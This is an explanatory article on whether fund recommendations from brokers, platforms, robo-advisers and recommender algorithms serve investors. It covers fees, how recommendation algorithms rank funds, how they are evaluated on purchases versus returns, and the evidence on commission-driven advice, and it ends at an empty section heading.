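# Fund recommendations by platforms, advisers and algorithms: do they serve investors?

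## What is a fund recommendation, and what would serve the investor?

A fund recommendation is any advice, list or ranking that points a person towards particular investment funds. It may come from a human adviser or from software, and it may be tailored to one person's circumstances or be the same for everyone. In the US alone, a mid-2026 comparison of active and passive funds by Morningstar, a company that rates funds, covered about 9,200 funds. Few people saving for retirement will research more than a handful, so whoever recommends funds has a lot of influence over where investors put their money and what they pay to keep it invested.

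### Funds, benchmarks and fees

An investment fund pools many people's money to buy a portfolio of shares, bonds or other assets, and each investor shares in the gains and losses in proportion to their stake. American investors mostly use mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs). A mutual fund sells and buys back its own shares at a price it calculates once a day, while ETF shares trade on a stock exchange like the shares of a company. Most funds spread money across many holdings, but staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, note in *Characteristics of Mutual Funds and Exchange-Traded Funds (ETFs)* that some ETFs track a single stock.

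A market index such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies, measures how a basket of securities performs. An index fund (or passive fund) holds the securities in an index, or a representative sample, and so earns roughly the index's return less costs. The manager of an active fund chooses what to buy and sell, usually to try to beat an index, and has to pay for analysts and more trading. Li (2026), in *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025*, put the average cost of active equity mutual funds in the US at 0.64% of the investor's money a year, against 0.05% for index equity mutual funds. Li is an economist at the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association. By the end of 2025 index funds held 52% of the assets in US long-term funds, up from 19% in 2010.

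Those costs are expressed as an expense ratio, which is a fund's annual running costs as a percentage of its assets. The money comes out of the fund, so investors don't receive a bill. Because the differences between funds are small, people in the industry count them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The gap between 0.64% and 0.05% is 59 basis points.

Small differences in fees compound. Suppose two people each put $10,000 into funds whose holdings earn 5% a year before costs, and leave the money alone for 30 years. One fund charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.0%. If the fee is subtracted from the return each year, the final amount is $10,000 × (1 + return − fee)³⁰.

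| Annual fee | Return after fee | Value after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | $43,219 |
| 0.2% | 4.8% | $40,817 |
| 1.0% | 4.0% | $32,434 |

The more expensive fund pays out $8,383 less than the cheaper one, a shortfall of about 20%. This consists of the fees and the growth they would have earned. The percentage hardly depends on market returns, and at 7% a year before costs it is still about 20%. The SEC staff's *Updated Investor Bulletin* on fees gives a similar example, in which $100,000 grows at 4% a year for 20 years and an annual fee of 1% instead of 0.25% costs the investor nearly $30,000.

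### Six kinds of recommendation, and who pays for them

Many people now buy funds through an investment platform, a website or app where they can research, buy and hold funds from many managers. Several of the kinds of recommendation below appear on these platforms. Rankings and personalised lists come from recommender systems, software that selects or ranks products for a user.

| Kind | What the investor gets | Where the recommender's money comes from |
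|---|---|---|
| Broker or adviser | Personal advice from a human being | Commission from the fund's side, or a fee from the client |
| Best-buy list | Funds that a platform's research staff have picked, the same for every client | Platform charge, revenue sharing, profit on own-brand funds |
| Ranking by past return | Funds in order of recent performance | The general income of the platform or website |
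| Personalised algorithm | Funds that software picks using data on the individual user | The general income of the platform |
| Robo-adviser | A whole portfolio, based on answers about goals and risk tolerance, often with continuing management | Annual fee, subscription, or profit on the client's cash |
| Chatbot | A written answer to a question | Subscription to the AI company, or nothing from the user |

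Commission is the traditional way of paying a broker. The buyer pays a one-off sales charge, called a "load", or the fund deducts a yearly distribution charge (in the US a "12b-1 fee", after the rule that allows it), most of which goes to the professional who made the sale. Which costs more depends on how long the buyer holds the fund. In an SEC example, one share class of a fund has a 4% load and another has a 1% yearly charge, so the yearly charge costs less only for someone who sells within four years.

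American investors have largely moved away from funds that charge loads or 12b-1 fees. Funds with neither charge took 46% of gross sales of long-term mutual funds in 2000 and 92% in 2025, by Li's count. Investors still pay for advice, but advisers now more often bill them directly, typically for about 1% of assets a year according to Morningstar's *2025 Robo-Advisor Report* (2025), and no expense ratio includes that fee. So part of the long fall in fund costs comes only from charging for advice separately. *2026 US Fund Fee Study* (Evens and McCann, 2026) also describes this shift. It has a separate category for funds that charge no load and no 12b-1 fee but may still practise revenue sharing, in which the fund manager pays part of its own fee to the broker or platform that sells the fund.

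Payments of this sort remain the usual arrangement in the European Union. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in its *Report on total costs of investing in UCITS and AIFs* (2025), a client who puts €10,000 into a typical retail fund pays €148 a year in ongoing costs, of which €64 goes to the bank or broker that sold the fund. The client does not pay the €64 separately. ESMA thinks the €64 figure may be too low, since some of the firms that reported zero may have left the box empty.

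In the UK, by contrast, rules against commission took full effect for platforms in 2016, according to *Walking the aisles of the UK's fund supermarkets* (2017) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the markets regulator. British platforms therefore charge clients openly. Hargreaves Lansdown, the country's largest do-it-yourself platform, has cut its charge on the first £250,000 in funds from 0.45% to 0.35% a year and added £1.50 per fund trade, as the consumer group Which? reported in *Hargreaves Lansdown cuts fees*. Clients pay each fund's own expenses on top of this. If a platform sells funds run by its own company, the company also collects the management fee. Hargreaves Lansdown keeps its own funds off its best-buy list and takes no payment for a place on it, according to its *Wealth Shortlist FAQs*.

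Robo-advisers charge less than human advisers. The median fee across the 16 US services in Morningstar's *The Best Robo-Advisors of 2025* was 0.25% a year, usually with the expenses of the underlying funds on top. A flat subscription can cost small savers much more. Acorns, an app for investing spare change, charges at least $3 a month, which Morningstar calculates is 2.53% a year on the average account. Services with no advisory fee make money in other ways. Charles Schwab's basic robo-adviser, for example, holds between 6% and 30% of a client's portfolio in cash. In 2022, according to the report, Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges that it had put this cash in affiliated banks, where it earned money for Schwab but reduced clients' returns.

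Investors seldom pay separately for rankings and personalised lists. The platform's overall revenue funds them, so a platform that relies on revenue sharing also has an interest in which funds its software recommends. Any of these arrangements can create a conflict of interest, in which the recommender gains from a choice that is worse for the investor. Determining whether a conflict actually harms the investor requires measuring the investor's results.

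### What counts as serving the investor

The obvious first measure of a recommendation is net return, which is what the investor earns after all fees, including the adviser's and the platform's. On its own it is a poor test of advice, because in a year when shares rise 20% nearly any share fund looks like a good recommendation. Benchmark-adjusted return removes most of that problem by subtracting the return of a comparable index or category of funds.

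Even then the choice of benchmark can mislead. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio found in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* that 67% of active funds investing in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. But in the same six months, the index of medium-sized companies beat the S&P 500 by 7 percentage points and the index of small companies beat it by 14. A large-company fund that held some smaller companies could therefore improve its return relative to the S&P 500 without its manager having any skill at picking large ones.

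A recommended fund can also have high returns and still be bad for the person who buys it. Evens and McCann count one in five of the 1,538 funds launched in the US in 2025 as leveraged equity funds, which use borrowing or derivatives to magnify market moves. These funds charged 1.17% on average and generally do not suit long-term investors. After a strong year, such a fund can top a ranking by recent return, and a person with modest savings who finds it there may end up with a concentrated bet. Recommendations should therefore also be judged on diversification and on fit with the person's risk tolerance, meaning how large a loss they could bear without selling in a panic or having to change their plans. A portfolio can also be too cautious for the person, which over 30 years costs them a lot in missed returns.

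Time saved is harder to value. If a recommendation leads an investor to a fund as good as the one they would have found after twenty hours of comparing, it has saved them twenty hours. Cost is the easiest yardstick to apply because the investor can look it up before buying.

### Compared with what?

Each of these measures should be judged against what the same investor would have done without the recommendation. Jones's *Best Buys and Own Brands* reports a study of ten years of best-buy lists on UK platforms. After fees, the recommended funds beat a broad benchmark by 0.08% a year, while the other funds on sale on the same platforms trailed their benchmark by 0.86% a year. The lists were therefore worth almost a percentage point a year to a client who would otherwise have picked at random from those other funds, but very little to one who would otherwise have bought a cheap index fund. For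 somebody who would have left the money in a current account, the gain from investing at all may be much larger than either figure.

Blind picking is probably too low a benchmark, though. The average US equity mutual fund had an expense ratio of 1.09% in 2025, but the average weighted by the money in each fund was 0.40%, because investors had put most of their money in cheaper funds. Morningstar finds a similar pattern in returns. Over ten years, the active funds that held more of investors' money did better than a simple average of active funds in 16 of 20 categories. A recommender that beats the average available fund may therefore do no better than its customers would have done without it.

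But many of those customers had help. Bogdan and Schrass (2026), in *What US Households Consider When They Select Mutual Funds, 2025*, found that 49% of fund-owning households held funds bought through an investment professional, and others choose from a menu that an employer has already screened, so there is little unaided behaviour to observe. People who seek advice also differ from people who don't in ways such as wealth and confidence, so we can learn little about the effect of advice by simply comparing the two groups. Experiments that show recommendations to some people at random, and studies of what changed when a list or a rule changed, deserve more weight.

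### Do past winners keep winning?

Many recommendations are based, openly or not, on past returns, which investors want to know. In Bogdan and Schrass's survey, 48% of fund-owning households said a fund's past performance was very important to their choice. About the same share said this of fees, but only 19% said it of ratings.

The best-known regular test of whether fund performance lasts comes from S&P Dow Jones Indices. The company earns money from index funds that license its indexes, so it benefits when active managers look bad, but its method is easy to check and it uses a University of Chicago database that includes funds that later closed. It ranks funds each year and counts how many of the winners stay on top. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, followed the 334 large-company funds in the top half for 2021 and found that 4.5% stayed there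 in every year to 2025. Of the 164 funds in the top quarter for 2021, none stayed there throughout. Both results are about what chance would produce, since luck alone would have kept 6.25% of the first group, or one in sixteen, in the top half and fewer than one fund of the second in the top quarter.

Over shorter periods, strong performance sometimes persists. Of the large-company funds in the top half for 2023, 49% were there again in both 2024 and 2025, about double the 25% that chance predicts. An investor looking only at those years could reasonably conclude that winners repeat. But of the funds in the top half for 2021, 59% stayed there in 2022 and only 7% stayed there through 2023. The most likely explanation is that funds holding the same kind of shares do well together until other kinds start to do better, so a run of good years is weak evidence of a manager's skill.

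Top funds repeat their success even less often when whole periods are compared instead of strings of single years. Of the large-company funds in the best quarter over 2020–2022, 6% were in the best quarter over the next three years, compared with 49% of those that had been in the worst quarter. Among small-company funds, 58% of the best quarter for 2016–2020 fell into the worst quarter for 2021–2025. In Europe, Edwards, Di Gioia and Smith found that 16% of 408 global equity funds in the top half on their five-year record to 2020 stayed there.

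US high-yield bond funds, which lend to riskier companies, are an exception. Of the best-performing quarter of these funds in 2016–2020, 47% stayed in the top quarter over the next five years, though the sample was small (18 of 38 funds). Very bad records are also somewhat informative. Managers merged or closed 23% of the worst-performing quarter of US equity funds within five years, compared with 10% of the best-performing quarter.

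Cost is a better predictor of a fund's success. InvestmentNews reported in *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* that just over 40% of active funds survived and beat the average passive fund in their category in the year to June 2026, while about 75% failed to do so over ten years. Choosing from the cheapest fifth of active funds raised the odds of success in 16 of the 20 categories that Morningstar examined. In some categories, including funds that hold a broad mix of large US companies, the cheapest funds succeeded more than twice as often as the most expensive.

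## How does a recommender system choose which funds to show?

Some fund lists rank funds only by past returns, which are the easiest thing for software to sort by but a weak guide to future returns. Other systems choose funds based on what similar customers bought, the user's own profile, or a forecast of which prices will rise. Many combine several of these methods.

### Sorting by trailing return

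A trailing return is the percentage change in a fund's value over a fixed recent period, usually with any payouts added back. To rank funds by one-year return, the software divides each fund's value today by its value a year ago, subtracts 1 and sorts the results. It uses no data about the user, so everyone sees the same order. The designer chooses how long the period is, whether bond funds are ranked with share funds and how many funds fit on the screen, and each choice affects which funds users see. *The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors* (2023) examines a platform that shows the five funds of the same type with the highest annual return. The recommended funds drew more buyers and more money.

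### Learning from other customers' purchases

Many "customers also bought" lists use collaborative filtering, which assumes that people whose past purchases overlap will go on buying similar things. The method needs only a table of who bought what. Suppose a small platform has three customers and four funds, and a 1 in its table means that the customer has bought the fund.

| Investor | Technology | Clean energy | Biotech | Utilities |
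|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The software first works out how alike two customers u and v are. A common measure, cosine similarity, is:

sim(u, v) = (number of funds both hold) ÷ √(number u holds × number v holds)

Ana and Ben have one fund in common and hold two each, so their similarity is 1 ÷ √4 = 0.5. Ana and Cleo also come out at 0.5. The software then scores each fund f that Ana doesn't hold by adding up the similarities of the customers who do hold it:

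score(u, f) = Σ sim(u, v) × r(v, f), summed over all other customers v

Here r(v, f) is the entry in the table. For Ana, Biotech scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and Utilities scores 0, so she sees Biotech. By the same calculation, Ben sees Technology and Cleo sees Clean energy.

No customer is shown Utilities, because this method can't recommend a fund that no customer has bought. Real platforms have the same problem on a larger scale. *FAR-Trans* (Sanz-Cruzado, Droukas and McCreadie, 2024) is a public dataset of the trading records of 29,090 customers of a large European financial institution, covering shares, bonds and mutual funds from 2018 to 2022. The customers traded only 321 of the 806 assets, and the 12 most popular made up more than half of all trades.

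Some platforms have ratings instead of ones and zeros. Fu and Li, in *Research on Fund Product Recommendation Based on Investor Profiles*, use a version of the formula that starts from the user's own average rating and adds a weighted average of how far similar users rated the fund above or below their own averages. This stops a few generous raters from pushing a fund up everyone's list. Instead of comparing customers, newer methods give each customer and each fund a short list of numbers, adjust the numbers until customers' lists closely match those of the funds they bought, and use the closeness of the match as the score.

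### Matching funds to a profile

Another approach compares a fund's attributes with the investor's tastes. Fu and Li collected comments from the forums of Eastmoney, a Chinese fund platform, and gave each investor a weight for labels such as fund type, risk level, manager, theme and investment style. A label weighs more if the investor often comments on funds that carry it, and less if many funds carry it. Each fund has weights for the same labels. The match is the cosine similarity between the investor's weights and the fund's, which is calculated by multiplying the two weights for each label, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the two vectors' lengths.

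One recommender system uses collaborative filtering to pick twice as many candidate funds as it needs, then keeps the half that best matches the investor's profile. In a test with 302 investors and 1,608 funds, it recovered more of the ratings held back for testing than ordinary collaborative filtering did. The researchers called its accuracy "not particularly ideal" and didn't examine whether the recommended funds made money.

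A profile can also come from a questionnaire. The institution behind the FAR-Trans data asks customers 25 questions, in line with EU suitability rules, and sorts them into four risk groups from conservative to aggressive. For 7,141 customers, about a quarter of the total, it inferred the risk group from other data, such as estimated salary. Software that filters funds by risk group will pass on any mistakes in those inferences.

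### Predicting returns from prices

A fourth method uses no information about customers and tries to forecast which assets will do best. The software turns each asset's past prices into indicators, such as its average price, its volatility (how much the price swings) and its momentum (how fast it has been rising or falling). It learns from past data how these indicators related to returns over the following six months, then uses today's indicators to forecast each asset's return and ranks the assets by forecast. A random forest is a popular choice for this. It averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data. Again, everyone gets the same list unless another step filters it.

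### Language models, knowledge graphs and reinforcement learning

A knowledge graph stores facts as links, for example from a fund to its manager or to the index it tracks. Gan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Which Matters Most in Making Fund Investment Decisions?*, describe how Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, uses one to recommend funds. The graph helps the software to treat two funds as similar even if no customer holds both. The system then models a user's personal interest separately from their conformity, meaning their tendency to buy what the crowd buys:

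final score = γ × conformity score + (1 − γ) × interest score

γ runs from 0 for the least popular fund to 1 for the most popular, so the score of the most popular fund depends entirely on how far the user follows the crowd. The system also learns a representation of the user's risk preference, but that has no term of its own in the final score.

Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations*, use a large language model to choose assets. They turn a customer's trades into one knowledge graph and summaries of asset prices into another, put both in the model's prompt and ask for assets to buy for the next 180 days. They train the model with a method that needs only a yes or no label for each example answer. An asset is labelled yes if the customer bought it in the following 180 days and its price rose.

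In reinforcement learning, software makes a choice, receives a reward and adjusts. Because real feedback on funds is scarce, *Enhancing Fund Recommendations with Multi-round Feedback-based Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a system on a simulated user who rates its suggestions over several rounds. The quality of the system is therefore limited by the quality of the simulation. *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender* (2025) describes a design in which a chatbot talks to the client, a second component infers the client's risk tolerance, and a third uses reinforcement learning to divide the money among assets.

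### Two ways to score a list

Researchers mostly test these systems on old data. They pick a past date, let the system see only what came before it, and compare its list with what happened next. One test is whether the list contains what the customer went on to buy, and the usual measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. For a list of k assets:

DCG@k = rel₁ ÷ log₂(2) + rel₂ ÷ log₂(3) + … + relₖ ÷ log₂(k + 1)

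nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ DCG@k of the best possible list

Here relⱼ is 1 if the customer bought the asset in place j during the test period and 0 otherwise. A correct recommendation adds 1 to the DCG in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. *Investors Are (Not) Always Right* (Sanz-Cruzado, McCreadie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a customer buys the first four of five recommended assets, plus others that are not on the list. The DCG is 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43 = 2.56, and a perfect list of five would score 2.95, so the nDCG is 2.56 / 2.95 = 0.87.

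The other test is whether the assets made money. Return on investment, or ROI, is the average return from putting equal amounts into each:

ROI@k = (1 ÷ k) × Σ (end price − start price) ÷ start price

The five assets in the example lost 5.60% on average. The only one that rose was the one the customer didn't buy.

The two scores can rank competing systems in opposite orders. Suppose that over the next six months Ana, Ben and Cleo each buy the fund that collaborative filtering picked for them. A price-forecasting system recommends Utilities to all three, and none of them buys it.

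| System | Ana's fund | Ben's fund | Cleo's fund | nDCG | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | Biotech (−6%) | Technology (−12%) | Clean energy (−9%) | 1 | −9% |
| Price forecast | Utilities (+4%) | Utilities (+4%) | Utilities (+4%) | 0 | +4% |

If each of them invested €1,000, they lost a total of €270 on recommendations with a perfect nDCG. The other list would have earned them €120, but only if they had followed it.

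Neither score shows whether a list would change what people buy, because these tests compare the list with purchases that people made without seeing it, as *One Basket, Many Experts* (Unno, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) points out. Measuring that effect takes a live experiment. ROI also ignores risk and what a cheap index fund would have earned.

### What happens when researchers measure both

In *On Transaction-Based Metrics as a Proxy for Profitability of Financial Asset Recommendations* (2022), Sanz-Cruzado, McCreadie and colleagues tested 12 recommendation methods on data from Greek investors. Methods that were better at predicting customers' purchases tended to pick less profitable assets, the opposite of what would happen if customers were good investors. Methods that learned from customers' trades lost money over the medium term.

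The FAR-Trans benchmark of 2024 repeated the comparison on public data with 11 methods, 61 start dates, lists of ten assets and a six-month test period. These are some of the results, with the return as a monthly average:

| Method | nDCG@10 | Monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on prices | 0.024 | 2.59% |
| Collaborative filtering, similar customers | 0.160 | 1.19% |
| Assets picked at random | 0.011 | 0.71% |
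| Most popular assets | 0.271 | 0.06% |
| LightGCN, a newer form of collaborative filtering | 0.340 | 0.04% |
| Market average | – | 0.79% |
| Customers' own average | – | 0.18% |

LightGCN predicted purchases best, but its picks earned less than random ones. The customers did much worse than the market, so a system that learned to copy their purchases did poorly too. But the simple method of comparing customers, much like the one in the Ana example, beat the market and still predicted purchases fairly well.

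The random forest's return of 2.59% a month would compound to about 36% a year, and it would be surprising if that lasted. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues chose each method's settings by its six-month return on three dates, two of which fall inside the test period, which probably inflates the reported returns. The data also come from one institution over a few unusual years that include the Covid crash.

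*Investors Are (Not) Always Right* extends the 2022 study from one year to two and adds a proof that the two kinds of score are independent. The negative link between them therefore comes from how these customers invested. They often failed to beat the market, and their results depended heavily on when they bought and how long they held.

Spadea and Seneviratne tested their language model on FAR-Trans data from December 2021 to November 2022, using three hit rates for its top three assets. Pref@3 is based on the assets that the customer bought in the next 180 days, Prof@3 on those that rose in price, and Comb@3 on those that did both. The best scores were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.37 respectively, each from a different version of the system. Most of the older methods beat the language models on Prof@3, but the language models did better on Pref@3 and Comb@3.

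The best Comb@3 score came from a version that received no data about the customer or the market. Spadea and Seneviratne suggest that their models had absorbed general financial patterns in training. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned which assets this institution's customers usually buy, which would make it close to a list of popular assets. Judging by the standard error, the score comes from about 78 test cases, so its lead over some other versions could easily be chance. Giving the model both knowledge graphs never produced the best Comb@3 at any model size. Prof@3 is a lenient test of profit, because it counts a 0.1% gain the same as a doubling. Even so, a follow-up, *Parallel and Multi-Stage Knowledge Graph Retrieval for Behaviorally Aligned Financial Asset Recommendations* (2025), uses Comb@3 as its main measure.

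In July 2026 Unno, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expert-Following Strategies in Financial Asset Recommendation*, tried something that needs no complicated model. They ranked the customers in FAR-Trans by past return, called the top few per cent experts and recommended what the experts had bought:

score(f) = Σ max(expert's return, 0) × number of times the expert bought f, summed over all experts

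| Method | Six-month return | nDCG@10 | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the top 5% | 24.6% | 0.176 | 1.19 |
| Following the top 20% | 13.1% | 0.185 | 0.58 |
| Most popular assets | 10.0% | 0.201 | 0.35 |
| Random forest on prices | 21.8% | 0.008 | 1.90 |
| Market average | 8.0% | 0.007 | 3.33 |

Following the experts, defined as the top 5%, earned the highest return and predicted purchases nearly as well as popularity did. Holding a little of everything earned less but had a far higher Sharpe ratio, which divides return by volatility. The return from following experts nearly halves under a looser definition of expert, and the study assumes that trading costs nothing. Its ten test runs overlap heavily, so its significance tests look stronger than they should.

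The same laboratory's November paper limits the choice to 92 regularly traded shares, with no funds, and tries to make the experts' list less risky. The experts tend to concentrate on a few popular shares that rise and fall together, so Unno and colleagues keep the top eight picks and replace the last two with the shares whose prices move least in step with the rest. This raised the Sharpe ratio, which measures return for the risk taken, from 1.79 to 2.06, while nDCG fell from 0.391 to 0.377. Replacing four picks raised the Sharpe ratio to 2.12, but in a stricter test on six separate half-years the gain appeared in only four and was not statistically significant. Holding equal amounts of all 92 shares gave a ratio of 2.16, higher than for any of these lists.

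The experts' nDCG of 0.391 here is more than twice their score in July. The pool of shares is smaller, and this test also gives credit when customers buy more of something they already own. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the papers use the same dataset.

### What commercial platforms optimise

Until recently most academic studies used only one of the two measures, as Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues point out. The few companies that have described their own systems mostly write about purchases. The most explicit account is from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, whose platform LiCaiTong sells funds through an app. Weng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Transaction Value Optimization for Precise Marketing in FinTech Platforms*, state the goal of its promotions as the largest possible total of customer purchases. For each user and each type of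 fund, the system estimates:

expected transaction value = chance of a click × chance of buying after a click × expected amount

The system scores each fund type for a user by multiplying the chance of a purchase by its expected amount. A 0.1% chance of a 20,000-yuan purchase scores 20 yuan, which ranks above a 0.3% chance of a 5,000-yuan purchase, at 15 yuan. The system then assigns one fund type to each user so that the total score is as high as possible within two limits. Contracts with fund companies require each type to reach a set number of users, and nobody may receive a type riskier than their recorded risk tolerance. The second limit protects the customer, but the score doesn't include the fund's future return or its fees.

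Live tests, each on 10 million users, show how the company arrived at this goal. An early version raised the number of purchases by 7% but reduced the money customers put in by 9%, so the team began predicting amounts as well. The later system brought in 54% more money per thousand promotions than the one it replaced. Adding data on which merchants users pay, a clue to how much cash they have, brought in another 16%. These tests didn't measure what customers earned afterwards.

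Ant Group judged its system similarly, with a live test over about ten days in 2022 in which 3.1% more users clicked and 6.9% more bought. J. Safra Sarasin, a Swiss private bank, gave broader reasons for its recommender. In a talk titled *Affinity is in the AIRS*, Chirkina and Jeroense list investment ideas with a "high acceptance probability", quality control, more engaged clients, greater use of online banking and less work for client managers.

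Tencent's paper doesn't disclose what fund companies pay for their guaranteed audience, and its tests are several years old, so the system may have changed. An outsider also can't tell from a list of funds whether the platform's earnings on each one affected the order. Techniques for taking earnings into account exist. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a review covering many industries, describes standard measures such as Revenue@k and Profit@k, which add up what the seller makes from recommended products that users buy. A fund platform that receives a share of each fund's fee could easily include that share in its ranking formula, and customers would see the same kind of list as before.

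## Do brokers and advisers paid by commission recommend worse funds?

For decades, brokers have been able to favour the funds that pay them, so there is far more research on them than on platforms' ranking formulas. In US data, funds sold through brokers have mostly earned less than funds that investors buy directly, even before subtracting the cost of the broker. Economists disagree about why, and about whether the clients would have done better on their own.

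### How large a commission changes the advice?

Inderst and Ottaviani's *Financial Advice* (2012) models an adviser choosing between two funds, A and B. After talking to the client, the adviser thinks there is a probability q that A is the better fit and 1 − q that B is. The fund companies pay commissions of a for fund A and b for fund B. If the client buys the wrong fund, the adviser suffers a penalty w, which stands for fines, complaints, lost business and a bad conscience.

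Recommending A is worth a − w(1 − q) to the adviser, and recommending B is worth b − wq. The adviser therefore recommends A whenever

a − b > w(1 − 2q)

The left side is the extra commission. The right side is the extra expected cost of recommending A to someone whom B probably suits better. Solving for q gives the lowest probability at which the adviser still recommends A:

q* = 1/2 − (a − b) ÷ 2w

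Suppose fund A pays an adviser a $500 commission, fund B pays $100, and a wrong sale costs the adviser $1,000. If A has a 35% chance of being the better fit for a client, recommending A instead of B raises the chance of a wrong sale from 35% to 65%. This costs the adviser $300 on average but brings in another $400, so the adviser recommends A. If A paid $300, the extra $200 wouldn't cover the cost, and the adviser would recommend B.

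To see the effect on all of an adviser's clients, assume that every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally common.

| Extra commission on A | Adviser recommends A if its chance of fitting is at least | Clients who get the right fund |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 75% |
| $400 | 30% | 71% |
| $800 | 10% | 59% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 50% |

The first $400 of the commission gap lowers the accuracy of the advice by four percentage points, and the next $400 lowers it by twelve. A small gap misdirects only clients for whom the two funds were nearly equal, while a large one also misdirects clients for whom A was clearly wrong. At $1,000 the adviser recommends A to everyone, so the advice is no better than a coin toss. Doubling w has the same effect on the advice as halving the commission gap.

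This version of the model assumes that each fund is right for somebody. But a dominated fund suits nobody, so q is 0 and the adviser sells it if the extra commission exceeds w.

Clients' scepticism affects how much commission fund companies choose to pay. Say the right fund is worth $2,000 to a client and the wrong one nothing. A naive client, who assumes the adviser is unbiased, thinks a recommended fund has a 75% chance of being right and will pay up to $1,500 for it. But if company A pays $400 more commission than its rival, its fund is right only 65% of the time when recommended, so it is worth $1,300. A wary client who sees the commissions works this out and won't pay more than that. So company A wins more recommendations by paying the extra commission but has to cut its price by $200, which makes the higher commission less attractive. Naive clients will still pay $1,500, so the company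 doesn't have to cut its price and they overpay.

Naive clients seem to be common. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about 6,000 recent buyers of investment products in Europe, in which more than half thought that advisers, or the staff of the company selling the product, gave completely independent advice. Naivety may also help explain why so many people have paid for advice through commission. If the alternative to fund A is buying nothing, then with the $400 gap a naive client expects to be told to buy half the time but is told to 70% of the time. A charge that only buyers pay therefore looks cheaper than it is, and the adviser and the fund company earn more from it than from an open fee.

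In these models, commissions can also steer clients towards the more efficient product, because a company with lower costs can afford to pay higher commissions. Forcing companies to disclose commissions can therefore make the outcome worse. Commissions also pay salespeople to find clients. *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) analyses the problem this creates for a firm, since pay that rewards finding customers also tempts salespeople to sell them something unsuitable.

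Raising w, for example with larger fines, may not reduce the bias. In the model in *When Liability is Not Enough* (Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2022), companies pay advisers nonlinear bonuses, such as a lump sum for reaching a sales target. When the law penalises bad advice more heavily, the companies respond with larger bonuses and the bias stays the same.

In practice w may be fairly low. Reuter and Schoar's *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (2024) reviews a study of 1.2 million US advisers between 2005 and 2015. More than 7% had misconduct records. About half of those advisers lost their jobs, but many found work at other firms, in counties with fewer college graduates and more elderly investors.

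The same review describes a 2011 model by Stoughton, Wu and Zechner of "kickbacks", meaning payments from fund companies to the people who sell their funds. If clients are sophisticated, the payments finance aggressive marketing, and if they aren't, the payments are a form of price discrimination that subsidises advice to small investors. Investors pay more and earn less in both cases, but in the second, some small investors get advice that nobody would otherwise sell them at a price they'd pay. Much of the later argument about commission is about how much that advice is worth.

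### What broker-sold funds have earned

Fund databases record whether a fund reaches investors through brokers or directly. Bergstresser, Chalmers and Tufano (2009), in *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of Brokers in the Mutual Fund Industry*, compared the two groups for 1996 to 2004. They adjusted returns for risk, for example by subtracting what a share fund would have earned anyway from its exposure to the market and to well-known patterns such as momentum. They also added back 12b-1 fees, the yearly charges that mostly go to the seller, so that the comparison covers the quality of the funds and leaves out the price of the advice. Reuter (2015), in *Revisiting the Performance of Broker-Sold Mutual Funds*, summarises their figures:

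| Type of fund | Broker-sold minus direct-sold, each fund counted equally | The same, weighted by fund size |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | −0.93% a year | −0.77% a year |
| Bonds | −0.45% | −0.90% |
| Foreign shares | −2.08% | +1.83% |
| Money market | −0.08% | +0.04% |

The last column is closer to what clients earned, because it gives more weight to funds that held more of their money. Broker-sold US share and bond funds did badly on both measures. Among foreign share funds, the typical broker-sold fund did badly but the big ones did well. Bergstresser and colleagues also found that brokers were no better at moving money between asset classes than people who bought directly. They concluded that brokers either provide benefits that don't show up in returns or have serious conflicts of interest.

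The fund industry's Investment Company Institute told a US government hearing in 2015 that the gap had narrowed, especially when weighted by fund size. Reuter checked this with data for 2003 to 2012. Among actively managed US share funds, the equally weighted gap had fallen from 0.96% a year in the older study to about 0.05%, but the size-weighted gap had fallen only from 0.53% to about 0.4%. The institute was therefore right that the gap had narrowed, but it had done so mostly among smaller funds. Part of the change may also come from the data, since Reuter had to use a different supplier.

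Without adding back 12b-1 fees, the size-weighted gap was 0.65% to 0.70%. Reuter thinks the true cost to clients lies somewhere between the gaps with and without those fees added back, because brokers tend to steer clients to funds with above-average distribution charges. That is roughly $185 to $350 a year on $50,000. Across a wider range of funds, including bond and money market funds, he estimates the cost at 0.18% to 0.40%.

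Index funds would have been a better choice for many brokers' clients. Reuter found that among US share funds sold by brokers, active funds trailed index funds by 0.64% a year. Yet in 2012 index funds held less than 3% of the money in broker-sold US share funds.

Some of the harm occurs before the client meets an adviser, because brokers choose from a different set of funds. *Broker Incentives and Mutual Fund Market Segmentation* reports that only 3.3% of fund companies serve both broker clients and do-it-yourself investors. Companies that sell directly spend more on managing their portfolios than those that sell through brokers, because their customers watch performance. The arrival of cheap index funds seems to have widened the divide. According to a 2021 study that Reuter and Schoar discuss, direct-sold active funds responded to new Vanguard index funds by cutting their fees, while broker-sold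 funds raised theirs, probably because the more price-conscious clients had left their brokers.

### Following the payments

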